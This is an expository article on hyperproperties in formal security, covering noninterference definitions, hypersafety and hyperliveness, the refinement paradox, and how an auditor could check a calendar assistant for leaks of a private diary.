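# Security policies as hyperproperties and the refinement paradox

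## Traces, systems and the definition of noninterference

In computer security, a hyperproperty is a requirement on all the possible runs of a system taken together. Most software requirements apply to each run separately, such as the requirement that a program never divide by zero or that a server answer every request. Secrecy depends on how different runs compare. Someone who watches a login program run once, with one password, cannot tell whether it reveals the password, because that depends on what the program would have shown had the password been different. *Hyperproperties* (2009), by Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider, introduced the name and the general theory, but formal definitions of secrecy date back to the early 1980s. For most of the time since then, researchers have also known that a program can leak a secret even when it correctly implements a specification that keeps the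 secret. The theory of hyperproperties helps explain why.

### One secret bit

A simple example is a program that holds a secret bit, h, and prints one bit, o, on a screen that anyone can read. Researchers call secret data high and visible data low, after the security clearances of the people who may see them. A trace is the record of a single run. For this program a trace needs only two entries, so the pair (1, 0) can represent the run in which the secret was 1 and the screen showed 0. Traces of real software are long sequences of states or events. Clarkson and Schneider treat all traces as infinite by having a run that halts repeat its last state forever.

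A system is the set of all traces that a program can produce. The zero printer, a program that always prints 0, is the system {(0, 0), (1, 0)}. The one printer, which always prints 1, is {(0, 1), (1, 1)}. The copier, which prints its secret, is {(0, 0), (1, 1)}.

A trace property is a set of allowed traces. A system T satisfies the trace property P when every trace of T belongs to P, written T ⊆ P. In one example from Clarkson and Schneider, P contains every trace in which no network write comes after a file read. A single log with a file read at step 3 and a network write at step 9 is enough to show that the system violates P, whatever its other traces are. Access control is also a trace property, since an auditor can check each operation in a log against the rights of the user who requested it.

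A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, and since each system is a set of traces, it is a set of sets of traces. A system T satisfies a trace property P when T is a subset of P (T ⊆ P), and satisfies a hyperproperty H when T is an element of H (T ∈ H). This is the only formal novelty, and *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann, 2026) still introduces the subject this way. One can check a trace property one trace at a time, rejecting the system if any trace fails, but a hyperproperty must be checked against the complete set of traces.

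Every trace property can be expressed as a hyperproperty. For any trace property P, the set of all subsets of P is a hyperproperty, and exactly the same systems satisfy it. In the toy case, four possible traces make 15 non-empty systems. Any set of these systems defines a possible requirement, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 requirements. Hyperproperties can express all of them, while trace properties can express only 16.

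### Noninterference

Noninterference, the standard example of a requirement outside those 16, is older than the theory. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International in California introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) as the one simple notion from which they wanted to build every rule about who may learn what from a computer. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the other group sees.

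They made this exact for deterministic machines, in which the current state and the next command fix the next state. Take any sequence w of commands, issued by any mixture of users, run it from the machine's initial state, and note the output that some user u then sees. Now strike out of w every command that came from a member of group G, run the shortened sequence from the same initial state, and look at u's output again. G does not interfere with a group G′ when

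out(u, w) = out(u, w without G's commands)

for every user u in G′ and every sequence w. The same test works for a set of commands in place of a group of users. Suppose that the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file F do not interfere with u, and that F did not exist at the start. Then the system will always tell u that F does not exist, whatever other people have done to it in the meantime. Military-style secrecy is a bundle of such conditions: for each level of clearance, the users at that level or above must not interfere with the users below it.

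To put the toy program into this form, let h start at 0 and give the high user one command, which sets h to 1. In the copier, the screen shows 1 after that command and 0 when the command is removed, so the high user interferes with the low one. In the zero printer, the screen shows 0 both times. Each test compares two runs, as more recent definitions still do. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) defines noninterference as the condition that any two traces with the same low inputs also have the same low outputs. The toy program takes no low input, so all its traces must show the same bit to meet this condition.

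Noninterference is not a trace property. Suppose it were. Then for some set P of allowed traces, a system would be secure exactly when all its traces lie in P. The zero printer is secure, so P contains (0, 0) and (1, 0). The one printer is secure, so P contains (0, 1) and (1, 1). P therefore contains all four traces, so the union of the two systems must also be secure. But the union contains both (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have the same low inputs and different low outputs, so it violates noninterference. Hence no such P exists. Every trace of the union also occurs in a secure system, so checking traces one at a time cannot detect the violation.

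The argument can use the copier instead of the union, which a reader may consider secure because it can print either bit whatever the secret is. The copier consists of one trace from the zero printer, (0, 0), and one from the one printer, (1, 1). Since P admits both printers, it contains both traces and therefore admits the copier as well, even though the copier reveals its secret on every run. No trace property can express a definition of secrecy that accepts the two constant printers and rejects the copier.

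John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, had made essentially this argument fifteen years before *Hyperproperties*. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) started with a system that has every possible trace, which is secure because any high input can occur with any low output. He then selected the traces in which each high input reappears one step later as low output. The resulting system leaks, yet all its traces also belong to the secure system. McLean thanked his colleague Jim Gray for first pointing out to him that such policies are not sets of traces, and concluded that they are "sets of trace sets", which is how hyperproperties were later defined. Clarkson and Schneider credit him with the first formal treatment of security policies as properties of trace sets. He was studying composition, specifically which policies still hold when engineers connect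 one secure system to another. Clarkson and Schneider generalized the idea by allowing a hyperproperty to be any requirement on a set of traces, whether or not it concerns security.

Mean response time is their main example that doesn't involve a secret. A service contract may require the average response time over all runs of the system to stay below one second. If 99 runs each answer a single request in half a second and one run takes 20 seconds, the average is just under 0.7 seconds, so the system meets the contract. A system consisting of only the slow run would violate it. As with the copier, whether a trace is acceptable depends on the other traces in the set.

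McLean reports that Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had already noticed the case of average response time and did not regard it as a serious limitation, because the average over one long trace is a good substitute. McLean doubted that secrecy had such a convenient substitute. He considered calling a trace secure if its low events do not help in working out its high inputs. That would have meant borrowing from Kolmogorov complexity theory, which measures the information in a single string, and giving up the simplicity that made these policies attractive.

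### Two definitions for systems with free choice

Goguen and Meseguer's machines are deterministic, but specifications are often nondeterministic. A designer may leave open which of two threads runs first, or in what order a database returns its records. One sequence of inputs can then lead to many traces, and researchers disagreed about what noninterference should mean in that case. Two of their definitions recur throughout the literature. In the formulas below, low(t) is everything the low observer sees in the trace t, highin(t) is the high inputs in t, and t[0] is the first state of t.

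Observational determinism is the strict answer:

∀ t, t′ ∈ T: low(t[0]) = low(t′[0]) ⇒ low(t) = low(t′)

Observational determinism requires that if any two runs of the system look the same to the low observer at the start, they look the same to that observer throughout. The system may make free choices internally, but those choices must not affect what the low observer sees. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, built a programming language around this condition and credit the idea to McLean and to A. W. Roscoe. Their version deliberately counts two runs as alike even if one of them gets stuck partway, so a program can still leak information by failing to finish. They put that leak at one bit on average and, like most researchers in their field, chose to ignore it.

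Generalized noninterference is the tolerant answer. Daryl McCullough proposed it in the late 1980s, and the usual formula follows McLean's slightly weaker restatement:

∀ t₁, t₂ ∈ T ∃ t₃ ∈ T: highin(t₃) = highin(t₁) ∧ low(t₃) = low(t₂)

In words, the definition requires that for any two runs of the system there is a third that has the high inputs of the first and looks the same to the low observer as the second. Whatever the observer sees is therefore consistent with any secret the system can hold. The four traces in the toy case can be arranged in a two-by-two grid, with secrets down the side and outputs along the top. A system satisfies the definition if every secret it can hold occurs with the same set of outputs.

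| Program | Traces (h, o) | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero printer | (0, 0), (1, 0) | satisfied | satisfied |
| One printer | (0, 1), (1, 1) | satisfied | satisfied |
| Copier | (0, 0), (1, 1) | violated | violated, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) are missing |
| May print either bit | all four | violated | satisfied |

The definitions give different verdicts on the last program, and each verdict has some justification. Clarkson and Schneider point out that observational determinism forbids visible free choice even when it is harmless, for instance when it comes from a scheduler that no secret can influence. Generalized noninterference, however, depends only on which traces are possible, not on how likely they are. A program that prints h 99 times in 100 and the opposite bit otherwise has all four traces, so it passes.

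The formulas also differ in their quantifiers. Observational determinism has two "for all"s and no "there exists", so a system can violate it only through traces it has. The last quantifier in generalized noninterference is "there exists", so a system can violate it by lacking a trace that the formula requires. An implementer who settles some of the free choices in a specification removes traces, which can break generalized noninterference but never observational determinism.

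### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

Computer scientists have long divided trace properties into safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. The ban on network writes is a safety property. A guarantee that every request gets a response is a liveness property, because however long a client has waited, the response may still come. Clarkson and Schneider extended the division to hyperproperties by replacing the single unfinished trace with a finite set of unfinished traces.

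- A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every violation shows in finitely many finite traces that no further behavior can put right; observational determinism is an example, because two runs that start alike for the low observer and then visibly diverge settle the matter.
- It is k-safety if at most k such traces are always enough, as when a system splits a secret into k shares and must never, over all its runs together, output every one of them.
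- It is hyperliveness if any finite set of finite traces can still grow into a system that satisfies it, as with generalized noninterference, where further traces can always supply the missing combinations of high input and low view.

Observational determinism is 2-safety, meaning that at most two finite traces are needed to show any violation. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety. Some hypersafety policies are not k-safety for any k. For example, suppose a system may split its secret into any number of shares and must never output a complete set across its runs. Finitely many finite traces are still enough to show each violation, but no fixed number is enough for all of them. A limit on mean response time is hyperliveness, because however high the average is so far, a further run with enough quick responses can bring it below the limit.

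Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety hyperproperty and a hyperliveness hyperproperty. This extends a theorem about trace properties that Schneider published with Bowen Alpern in 1985. For example, a medical records system may have to keep its records confidential, which is a hypersafety requirement, and eventually notify patients whenever someone opens their files, which is a hyperliveness requirement.

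Noninterference is a less obvious mixture of hypersafety and hyperliveness when programs either halt with a result or loop forever and the low observer can tell which happens. The program leaks if, of two runs with the same low inputs, one halts and the other loops. No finite portion of the two runs can prove this leak, because the run that has not yet halted might still halt with the same result, so the requirement is not hypersafety. It is not hyperliveness either, because once two such runs have halted with visibly different results, no continuation can satisfy the requirement.

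For trace properties, the theorem also provides a proof method, which is to show that the safety half holds at every step and that the liveness half cannot be put off forever. Clarkson and Schneider found a full counterpart only for k-safety, by running k copies of a system side by side. They left the rest of hypersafety and all of hyperliveness without a general method. Work on particular logics has since covered some of the remaining cases, but computer-checked proofs are still scarce. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey of the field, lists only a handful of formal developments that deal with hyperproperties.

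## A program that may print 0, 1 or the secret

Clarkson and Schneider give an example of a secure specification with an insecure implementation. A program holds a secret bit h, and its specification lets it print 0, 1 or h on each run. The option of printing h adds no new trace, because printing 0 or 1 already produces all four pairs of secret and output. The specification therefore has the same set of traces as a program that may print either bit, and that set satisfies generalized noninterference.

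Suppose a programmer implements the specification with code that always prints h. Only the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain. The specification allows both, but the program is now the copier, which reveals its secret every time.

Computer scientists call the programmer's step a refinement. A system T′ refines a system T when every trace of T′ is also a trace of T, written T′ ⊆ T. Much of formal software development relies on refinement. Developers begin with a loose specification, settle a few of its free choices at a time, and prove at each step that the new version does nothing the old one ruled out. Once the result is concrete enough to run, the proofs together show that it refines the original specification. The refinement paradox is that a system can satisfy a secrecy policy while one of its refinements violates that policy.

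### Counting the implementations

The toy program has 3 × 3 = 9 refinements, including itself. An implementation must print something whichever of the two secrets it holds, so for each secret it can keep the output 0, the output 1, or both.

| | h = 1: prints 0 | h = 1: prints 1 | h = 1: prints either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h = 0: prints 0** | secure (zero printer) | always leaks (copier) | leaks when the screen shows 1 |
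| **h = 0: prints 1** | always leaks (prints the opposite bit) | secure (one printer) | leaks when the screen shows 0 |
| **h = 0: prints either** | leaks when the screen shows 1 | leaks when the screen shows 0 | secure (original program) |

The three programs on the diagonal satisfy generalized noninterference, because the possible outputs are the same for both secrets. The other six violate it. Four of the nine are deterministic: two print a constant, and two reveal the whole bit. (The original program also has six non-empty subsets that contain traces for only one value of h. They pass the test trivially, but a program that receives its secret as an input cannot refuse half of the possible inputs.)

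The proportion of secure programs falls quickly as the secret grows. For an 8-bit secret and one printed bit, there are 2²⁵⁶ deterministic implementations, and all but two of them reveal something about the secret. These counts don't show how often real programmers choose a leaking version, since an honest programmer would have no reason to read the secret.

*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) considers a dishonest developer who wants to deliver a system containing a trap, together with a machine-checked proof that the system meets its specification. One specification describes an operation that returns either true or false. The malicious refinement returns true or false according to the lowest bit of a private key, then discards that bit, so repeated calls reveal the entire key. Another specification describes a login manager operation that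 lists the existing accounts in any order. The malicious version lists them in ascending order if the administrator's password is below a guessed value and in descending order otherwise. By changing the guess between calls, the developer can quickly work out the password, even though every list meets the specification.

Innocent design decisions can also cause leaks. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) uses the running example of a system with two low events, a and b, and one high event. Each event may happen at most once, and they may happen in any order. An observer who sees only a and b can infer nothing about the high event. Suppose a designer then adds a rule that b may happen only after a or the high event. The rule only removes traces, but an observer who sees b without a before it now knows that the high event has happened.

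### Which requirements survive

Refinement cannot break a trace property in this way. If a system T satisfies the trace property P, then T ⊆ P. If T′ refines T, then T′ ⊆ T, so T′ ⊆ P and T′ also satisfies P. As Mantel points out, this works because satisfaction and refinement are both subset relations, and the subset relation is transitive. A system satisfies a hyperproperty H if it is an element of H, but the system's subsets need not be elements of H.

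The hyperproperties that do survive are those that are subset closed, meaning that whenever a system satisfies H, each of its subsets does too. The proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose H is subset closed and T satisfies it. Any refinement T′ is a subset of T, so T′ satisfies H.
2. Suppose H is not subset closed. Then some system T satisfies H and has a subset T′ that does not. This T′ is a refinement of T, so refinement can break H.

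The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and Clarkson and Schneider call it "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. But it gives a test that depends only on the policy, so a developer can apply it before writing any code. Of the 32,768 possible requirements on the toy program, 167 are subset closed, including all 16 trace properties.

A more useful theorem is that every hypersafety hyperproperty is subset closed. Suppose H is hypersafety and T satisfies it, but some T′ ⊆ T does not. By the definition of hypersafety, there is a finite set M of finite traces, each the beginning of some run of T′, such that no system containing these beginnings can satisfy H. Every run of T′ is also a run of T, so T contains the same beginnings and must violate H, which contradicts the assumption. However, not every subset-closed hyperproperty is hypersafety. The requirement that every request eventually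 get a response is a trace property, so refinement preserves it, but it is a liveness property and not hypersafety.

Observational determinism is hypersafety, so if a program satisfies it, every refinement of that program does too. However, the original program does not satisfy it, and of the nine implementations, only the two constant printers do. Generalized noninterference is not subset closed, as the copier shows, so it is not hypersafety. Limits on mean response time are not subset closed either, since a refinement may keep only the slow runs.

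The theorem has a limitation for policies that apply only to a special class of systems. An encryption scheme has perfect indistinguishability if the probabilities of the possible ciphertexts are the same for every message. Perfect indistinguishability is hypersafety when only encryption schemes are considered, but a subset of a scheme's traces need not be an encryption scheme, so Clarkson and Schneider warn that ordinary stepwise refinement does not apply to this policy.

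### Two readings of free choice

A specification that says a program may print 0 or 1 can mean that the implementer decides which, or that the outcome must be unpredictable, with both bits possible on every run. Coglio (2025), in *Pop-Refinement*, calls the first under-specification and the second non-determinism. A cryptographic protocol that generates a nonce, a number meant for a single use, needs non-determinism, since an implementation that always produced the same number would defeat the purpose. A specification that lets a sorting routine use any algorithm needs only under-specification.

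A set of traces does not show whether the program's author meant the alternative outputs as real possibilities or as options the implementer may remove. Generalized noninterference relies on the first reading, in which the alternatives protect the secret, while refinement relies on the second. The paradox appears when someone proves the policy under the first reading and then refines the program under the second.

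McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, show the ambiguity with two specifications for a low variable l:

- Always set l to 0, or always set l to 1.
- Always set l to either 0 or 1.

An implementer of the first specification must choose between two constant programs, both of which are secure. The second specification also permits a program that sets l to the secret h. The usual mathematical models of programs treat the two specifications as identical. McIver and Morgan think this is right for everyday programming, where the difference does not matter, but the difference is decisive for secrecy.

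Under the permissive reading, the original program was never secure. McIver and Morgan measure a program's leakage by how much it can reduce an observer's uncertainty about h, assuming that an adversary settles every free choice in the most revealing way. On this measure, a program that may print 0 or 1 leaks one bit, as much as the copier does. They also quote A. W. Roscoe's remark that it would take a "high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. Roscoe required that the system look deterministic to the low observer, which leaves no visible choice that a refinement could resolve in a way that leaks h.

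That remedy also forbids harmless choices. A designer often wants a choice between 0 and 1 that cannot depend on h. McIver and Morgan tried adding such a blind choice to the ordinary algebra of programs and found that it leads to an absurd result. In the derivation below, a semicolon means "and then", and "blind" means setting l to 0 or 1 without reading h.

1. The blind choice overwrites l, so setting l to 0 beforehand changes nothing: blind = (l := 0; blind).
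2. Setting l to 0 also overwrites whatever was there, so l := 0 equals (l := h; l := 0).
3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives blind = (l := h; l := 0; blind). By the first equation, the last two commands reduce to blind, which leaves blind = (l := h; blind).
4. The blind choice may look at l, so one way to carry it out is to leave l as it is. Hence (l := h; blind) has the refinement l := h.

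A choice that cannot look at h therefore has a refinement that copies h. Each step looks harmless, so at least one familiar law must be given up. McIver and Morgan gave up the law used in step 2, because if l holds the secret even for a moment, an observer may have seen it, and overwriting l does not remove that knowledge. Their new model ruled out copying h as a refinement of a choice that cannot look at h, but it was complex, and they left open whether it could be made practical. Morgan later developed a refinement calculus for sequential programs that preserves secrecy. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) extends this calculus to infrastructures with many actors and policies.

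### Specifications as sets of systems

If ordinary refinement may break a policy, developers can check the policy again after every step or once at the end. Mantel considered repeated checking too much work and the final check a poor substitute, because blocking leaks after all the design decisions have been made can leave a system too restricted to use. His alternative is to correct each refinement as the designer makes it. The designer names the events to disable in particular states, and a refinement operator keeps the result secure by either disabling further events or leaving some of the named ones enabled. In the toy program, a designer who removes the trace (0, 1) creates a leak. Correcting it means either removing (1, 1) as well, so that the program always prints 0, or putting (0, 1) back, which restores the original program.

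A more general repair is to make the specification a set of acceptable systems instead of a single system. Implementers may then remove whole systems from the set, but not traces from a system. Clarkson and Schneider define refinement between hyperproperties this way, with H₁ refining H₂ when H₁ ⊆ H₂. For the toy program, the specification could be the set containing the zero printer, the one printer and the program that may print either bit. An implementer can narrow this set to any one of its members, but not to the copier, which is not in the set.

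When a specification is a set of systems, refinement preserves every hyperproperty for the same reason it preserves trace properties. If all the systems in the specification satisfy H, so do all the systems in any subset of it. The earlier failure arose because using a single system S as a specification, in the ordinary sense, means accepting every subset of S. Generalized noninterference holds for the original program but not for all its subsets, one of which is the copier. Clarkson and Schneider show that "S satisfies H" and "every subset of S satisfies H" are equivalent for every S only when H is subset closed.

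The new form can also distinguish the two readings. If the implementer may decide, the specification contains the program that always prints 0 and the program that always prints 1. If the outcome must stay unpredictable, it contains only the program that may print either bit. A specifier with no preference can include all three.

Coglio turned this into a development method called pop-refinement, where "pop" stands for "predicates over programs". The developer works in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and first formalizes the programming language. The initial specification is a condition that describes every acceptable program. Each later condition must logically imply the one before it, until the last describes a single program, written out in full.

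One of Coglio's two examples takes a low input and a high input, and produces a low output and a high output. The requirements are as follows:

- If the low input is not 0, the low output must be the low input plus 1.
- If the low input is 0, every number must be possible as the low output.
- The high output must be at least the sum of the two inputs.

Coglio proved that any program meeting these requirements satisfies generalized noninterference, and then derived the following program in six steps:

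```
if (lowIn == 0) {
    randomize lowOut;
} else {
    lowOut = lowIn + 1;
}
highOut = lowIn + highIn;
```

This example uses free choice in both senses. The requirement on the high output lets the implementer choose its value, and one of the steps chooses the exact sum. When the input is 0, all outcomes for the low output must stay possible, so no step can remove the randomization. In particular, the developer cannot replace it with a command that copies the high input.

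Pop-refinement can preserve requirements that don't appear in traces. Coglio's other example is a program that must compute 3x + 2y using at most three operations, each an addition or a doubling. No program that computes 3x and 2y separately stays within the limit, so a developer who starts that way has to backtrack and rewrite the formula as x + 2(x + y), which needs exactly three operations. Such dead ends are a drawback of the method. Each proof may succeed even after the development has become impossible, because a condition that no program can meet still implies every earlier condition.

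The guarantee also applies only to the text of the program. The proof takes "randomize" to mean that every number remains possible. If compiler writers treat it as a choice left to them, they can replace it with a constant or with the secret. Even a faithful compiler could use a generator that strongly favors the secret value, because the requirement concerns only which outputs are possible. Coglio suggests that a specification could state probabilities as well. The method has been available since 2014, but the page for Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project*, where it originated, describes only simple examples, so it is hard to judge how much work the method would take for large systems.

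### Whether it is a paradox

Jeremy Jacob discussed the problem in 1989, before it was named. He used the same definition of refinement as Mantel, in which refining a system may remove traces but not add any. Morgan cites Jacob for the refinement paradox, but Guttman, in *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*, points out that Jacob does not use the term. The term has stuck, and Kammüller still uses it.

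McIver and Morgan say that the refinement paradox is "of course not a paradox" and shows only that refinement preserves some desirable properties and loses others. They compare secrecy to speed, since a correct refinement of a fast program may be slow. The comparison is partly fair, but most specifications don't cover speed, so nobody expects refinement to preserve it. The copier is more surprising because someone has already proved its specification secure, using the same traces that define refinement. A limit on mean response time is a closer parallel, because the traces include the times and refinement can still break the limit.

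Jaeger and Hardin also suspect that "paradox" is an overstatement. They argue that refinement is extensional, meaning that it considers only a program's inputs and outputs, while confidentiality can be seen as intensional, because it restricts how the program arrives at a result. This distinction explains one variant of their login manager well. The variant always returns the prescribed list but waits for 10 or 20 units of time depending on the password. The specification does not mention time, so refinement does not compare it. The distinction explains the copier less well, because the copier's leak is visible in its inputs and outputs. An observer with no access to the code could find the leak by running the program once with each secret and comparing the screens.

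Jaeger and Hardin give another explanation, which fits the copier better. Refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, and there is no reason to expect it to preserve properties of the specification itself. The toy program's specification describes which outputs are allowed on each run, and the copier produces only those outputs. Generalized noninterference is a property of the complete list of allowed runs, which the programmer was free to shorten.

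## An auditor who sees one action

Suppose an assistant program answers meeting invitations for its owner. It can read the calendar she shares with her colleagues and her private diary. A colleague invites her to a meeting at an hour when the shared calendar is empty but the diary lists a medical appointment, and the assistant declines. An auditor with a complete record of this one run wants to know whether the assistant kept the diary private.

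At least three assistants could have produced the same record:

- The diary reader declines whenever the diary lists an appointment at the hour in question.
- The Tuesday refuser declines every invitation for a Tuesday.
- The coin tosser declines half of all invitations at random.

A colleague can learn about the diary only from the diary reader's replies. But an auditor who sees one action can't tell whether it came from the diary reader, just as someone who sees the toy program hold a 1 and print a 1 can't tell whether it copies its input or always prints 1.

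### Boundaries measured in bits

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a general definition of an intact boundary around a person or other living system. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. He divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the system, and the environment, E, is everything outside it. The boundary between them has an active part, A, through which the inside affects the outside, and a passive part, P, through which the outside affects the inside. Two quantities measure how much information bypasses these channels:

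Infil(φ) = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil(φ) = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values for all times t into one number, such as their average or maximum, and φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Infiltration is positive when information from the environment reaches the inside without passing through P. Exfiltration is positive when information from the inside gets out without passing through A.

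*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post based on Critch's work, links exfiltration to privacy, so exfiltration is the relevant quantity for the diary. In a simplified model, V is the diary, A is the shared calendar, P is the invitation, and E is the colleague and his inbox. The assistant is part of the rule that takes one state to the next. If the diary is equally likely to list an appointment or not, and the calendar and invitation stay fixed, then exfiltration when the reply arrives is 1 bit for the assistant that reads the diary and 0 for the other two assistants.

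These values are averages over the possible contents of the diary, so a single run does not determine them. If φ puts all its probability on the one history that took place, nothing is uncertain, and exfiltration is zero whichever assistant is running. If the probability that the diary lists an appointment is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the diary reader's exfiltration falls to about 0.47 bits, although its code is the same. To calculate exfiltration, the auditor needs to know how the assistant would have replied to other diary entries and how likely those entries were.

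The result also depends on where the auditor draws the boundary. Critch's formula treats A as already known, so information that leaves through A does not count. If the reply is one of the owner's own actions, and so part of A, even the diary reader has zero exfiltration. That may be correct if she told the assistant to consult her diary. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. He does not consider this a violation as long as each follows its own decision rule. A declined invitation does not show what the owner had agreed to, so the auditor would have to ask her.

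### An observer who can start again

An auditor can learn more by running the assistant again. Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who watches a system's states as they appear and may reset the system at any moment to start a new run. After any finite time, this observer has a finite set of unfinished traces. The set refutes a requirement if every system that could have produced those traces violates it, and confirms it if every such system satisfies it.

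The observer sees what the system does, but not that it is unable to do something. Clarkson and Schneider considered two other definitions, in which an observation also records that certain runs are impossible. They rejected both because nobody can observe this from outside a black box.

The table shows what an auditor can establish about four requirements. The entries for runs assume that the auditor knows nothing else about the system. The entries for code assume a system with finitely many states, because no algorithm can answer these questions for every program with unlimited memory.

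| Requirement | One run | Several runs after resets | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rule | can refute, cannot confirm | can refute, cannot confirm | can refute or confirm |
| Observational determinism | can do neither | two can refute, no number can confirm | can refute or confirm |
| Generalized noninterference | can do neither | can do neither | can refute or confirm, at a higher cost |
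| Probabilistic noninterference | can do neither | can give statistical evidence, but no proof | can refute or confirm, if the code fixes the probabilities |

If an access rule forbids the assistant to open the diary at night, a single log entry showing that it opened the diary at 3 a.m. proves a violation. No unfinished run can prove a violation of a liveness property, such as a rule that every invitation must eventually get a reply.

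An auditor needs two runs to refute observational determinism, because a system with only one run would satisfy it. If the calendar and the invitation are the same in both runs, but the assistant accepts in one and declines in the other, it has violated the requirement. The auditor can establish this without seeing the diary. However, the coin tosser would fail the same test, even though its replies reveal nothing about the diary.

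No number of runs can confirm either of these requirements. Both are subset closed, and the proof relies on this:

1. Let S be any system that could have produced the observed runs, and let B be any system that violates the requirement.
2. The union of S and B could also have produced the observed runs.
3. The union violates the requirement, since otherwise its subset B would satisfy it.

Generalized noninterference requires every low view to be possible with every high input. Suppose the auditor sees the assistant decline when there is an appointment and accept when there is none. Despite this apparent leak, the assistant would be secure if it could also accept when there is an appointment and decline when there is none. Clarkson and Schneider prove that, for every policy of this type, any observation can be extended to a system that satisfies the policy, because each policy has an operation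 that adds the missing traces to any set of traces and removes none.

Observed runs generally cannot confirm generalized noninterference either, because a later run may pair a new secret with a new output that cannot occur with the old secrets. Observed runs can sometimes confirm it if the auditor knows that the possibilities are limited. For example, the toy program has only four possible traces, so an auditor who knows this can confirm the requirement by seeing all four.

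Probabilistic noninterference requires each low view to have the same probability for every secret. Suppose an auditor runs an assistant 10 times with an appointment in the diary and 10 times without, and it declines in exactly the 10 runs with the appointment. An assistant that declines with a fixed probability q, whatever the diary contains, would produce this result with probability q¹⁰(1 − q)¹⁰, which is at most 1 in 1,048,576 (at q = ½). The result is very strong evidence of a leak, but it doesn't refute noninterference in the observer's strict sense.

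Clarkson and Schneider classify probabilistic noninterference as hypersafety for systems with finitely many states. This is consistent with the table because traces in their model can record the probability of each step. A finite set of those traces therefore shows the exact probabilities, whereas an auditor who sees only replies has to estimate them.

### Two copies of a four-line program

With access to the code, an auditor can prove observational determinism by a method called self-composition. Consider this assistant:

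```
x = diary;
if (busy) x = 1;
reply = x;
x = 0;
```

`busy` is 1 if the shared calendar has an entry at the hour in question, and `diary` is 1 if the diary has one. A reply of 1 declines the meeting. The last line erases the working variable `x`.

Self-composition turns a comparison between two runs into a question about one run of a larger program. The auditor copies the program, renames the variables in the copy, and runs the copy after the original:

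```
assume busy == busy2;
x = diary;    if (busy) x = 1;     reply = x;    x = 0;
x2 = diary2;  if (busy2) x2 = 1;   reply2 = x2;  x2 = 0;
assert reply == reply2;
```

The first line restricts the check to pairs of runs that look the same to a colleague at the start, though their diary bits may differ. The last line requires them to look the same at the end. An ordinary verification tool, with no built-in support for secrecy, can now search for a run that violates this requirement.

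There are eight cases. If `busy` is 1, both replies are 1, so all four cases pass. If `busy` is 0, each reply equals its own diary bit, so the check fails in the two cases where the diary bits differ. The program therefore violates observational determinism, and the two runs in either failing case prove it. Erasing `x` does not help, because the program has already copied it into `reply`.

If the programmer replaces the second line with `x = busy;`, then after that line `x` equals `busy` in the original and `x2` equals `busy2` in the copy. The first line of the combined program makes `busy` and `busy2` equal, so `x` and `x2` are equal, and so are the replies. This reasoning covers every pair of runs. It is an invariance argument, the standard way to prove safety properties, which uses a relation that holds as the program runs and rules out the bad outcome.

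Clarkson and Schneider generalized this method from two runs to k. They proved that for every k-safety requirement K, there is an ordinary safety property K* such that a system S satisfies K exactly when Sᵏ satisfies K*. Here Sᵏ is k copies of S running in parallel, and each state of Sᵏ is a list of k states, one from each copy. The proof constructs K* as follows:

1. Collect every set of at most k finite traces that is enough to refute K.
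2. Combine the traces in each set, step by step, into a single finite trace of Sᵏ. If a set has fewer than k traces, repeat some of them.
3. Let K* be the set of all traces that do not begin with one of these combined traces.

If S violates K, some set from step 1 consists of beginnings of runs of S. Executing those runs in parallel gives a trace of Sᵏ that violates K*. Conversely, any trace of Sᵏ that violates K* contains up to k runs of S that together show that S violates K.

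The main drawback of self-composition is size, since two copies of a system with a million states have up to a trillion combined states. Self-composition also doesn't cover generalized noninterference, which is not k-safety for any k. In *A temporal logic of security*, Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) noted that it does not seem able to express policies that mix "for all" and "there exists" over infinite runs. They introduced HyperLTL, a logic whose formulas can refer to several runs at once. They also gave an algorithm for checking formulas that switch between the two quantifiers at most once, which is enough for generalized noninterference.

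In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2023) compares how much memory it takes to check these policies on finite-state systems. Observational determinism needs memory logarithmic in the number of states, if the algorithm may guess. Generalized noninterference needs a polynomial amount, and each further switch between universal and existential quantifiers increases the memory exponentially.

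Finkbeiner also describes a method that needs less computation and treats the check as a game. One player builds the "for all" runs state by state, and the other tries to build the run that must exist. If the second player has a winning strategy, the requirement holds. But the second player may have no winning strategy even when the requirement holds, because they must choose each state before seeing how the first player's runs continue.

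### Watching the assistant at work

If the code is unavailable or too large to analyze, the auditor can install a monitor. The simplest type is an execution monitor, which watches one run and halts it before it breaks a rule. Schneider proved in 2000, before he and Clarkson developed the theory of hyperproperties, that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so the rule must be a trace property. The monitor must also act after finitely many steps, and nothing that would have happened later can undo the halt, so the rule must be a safety property.

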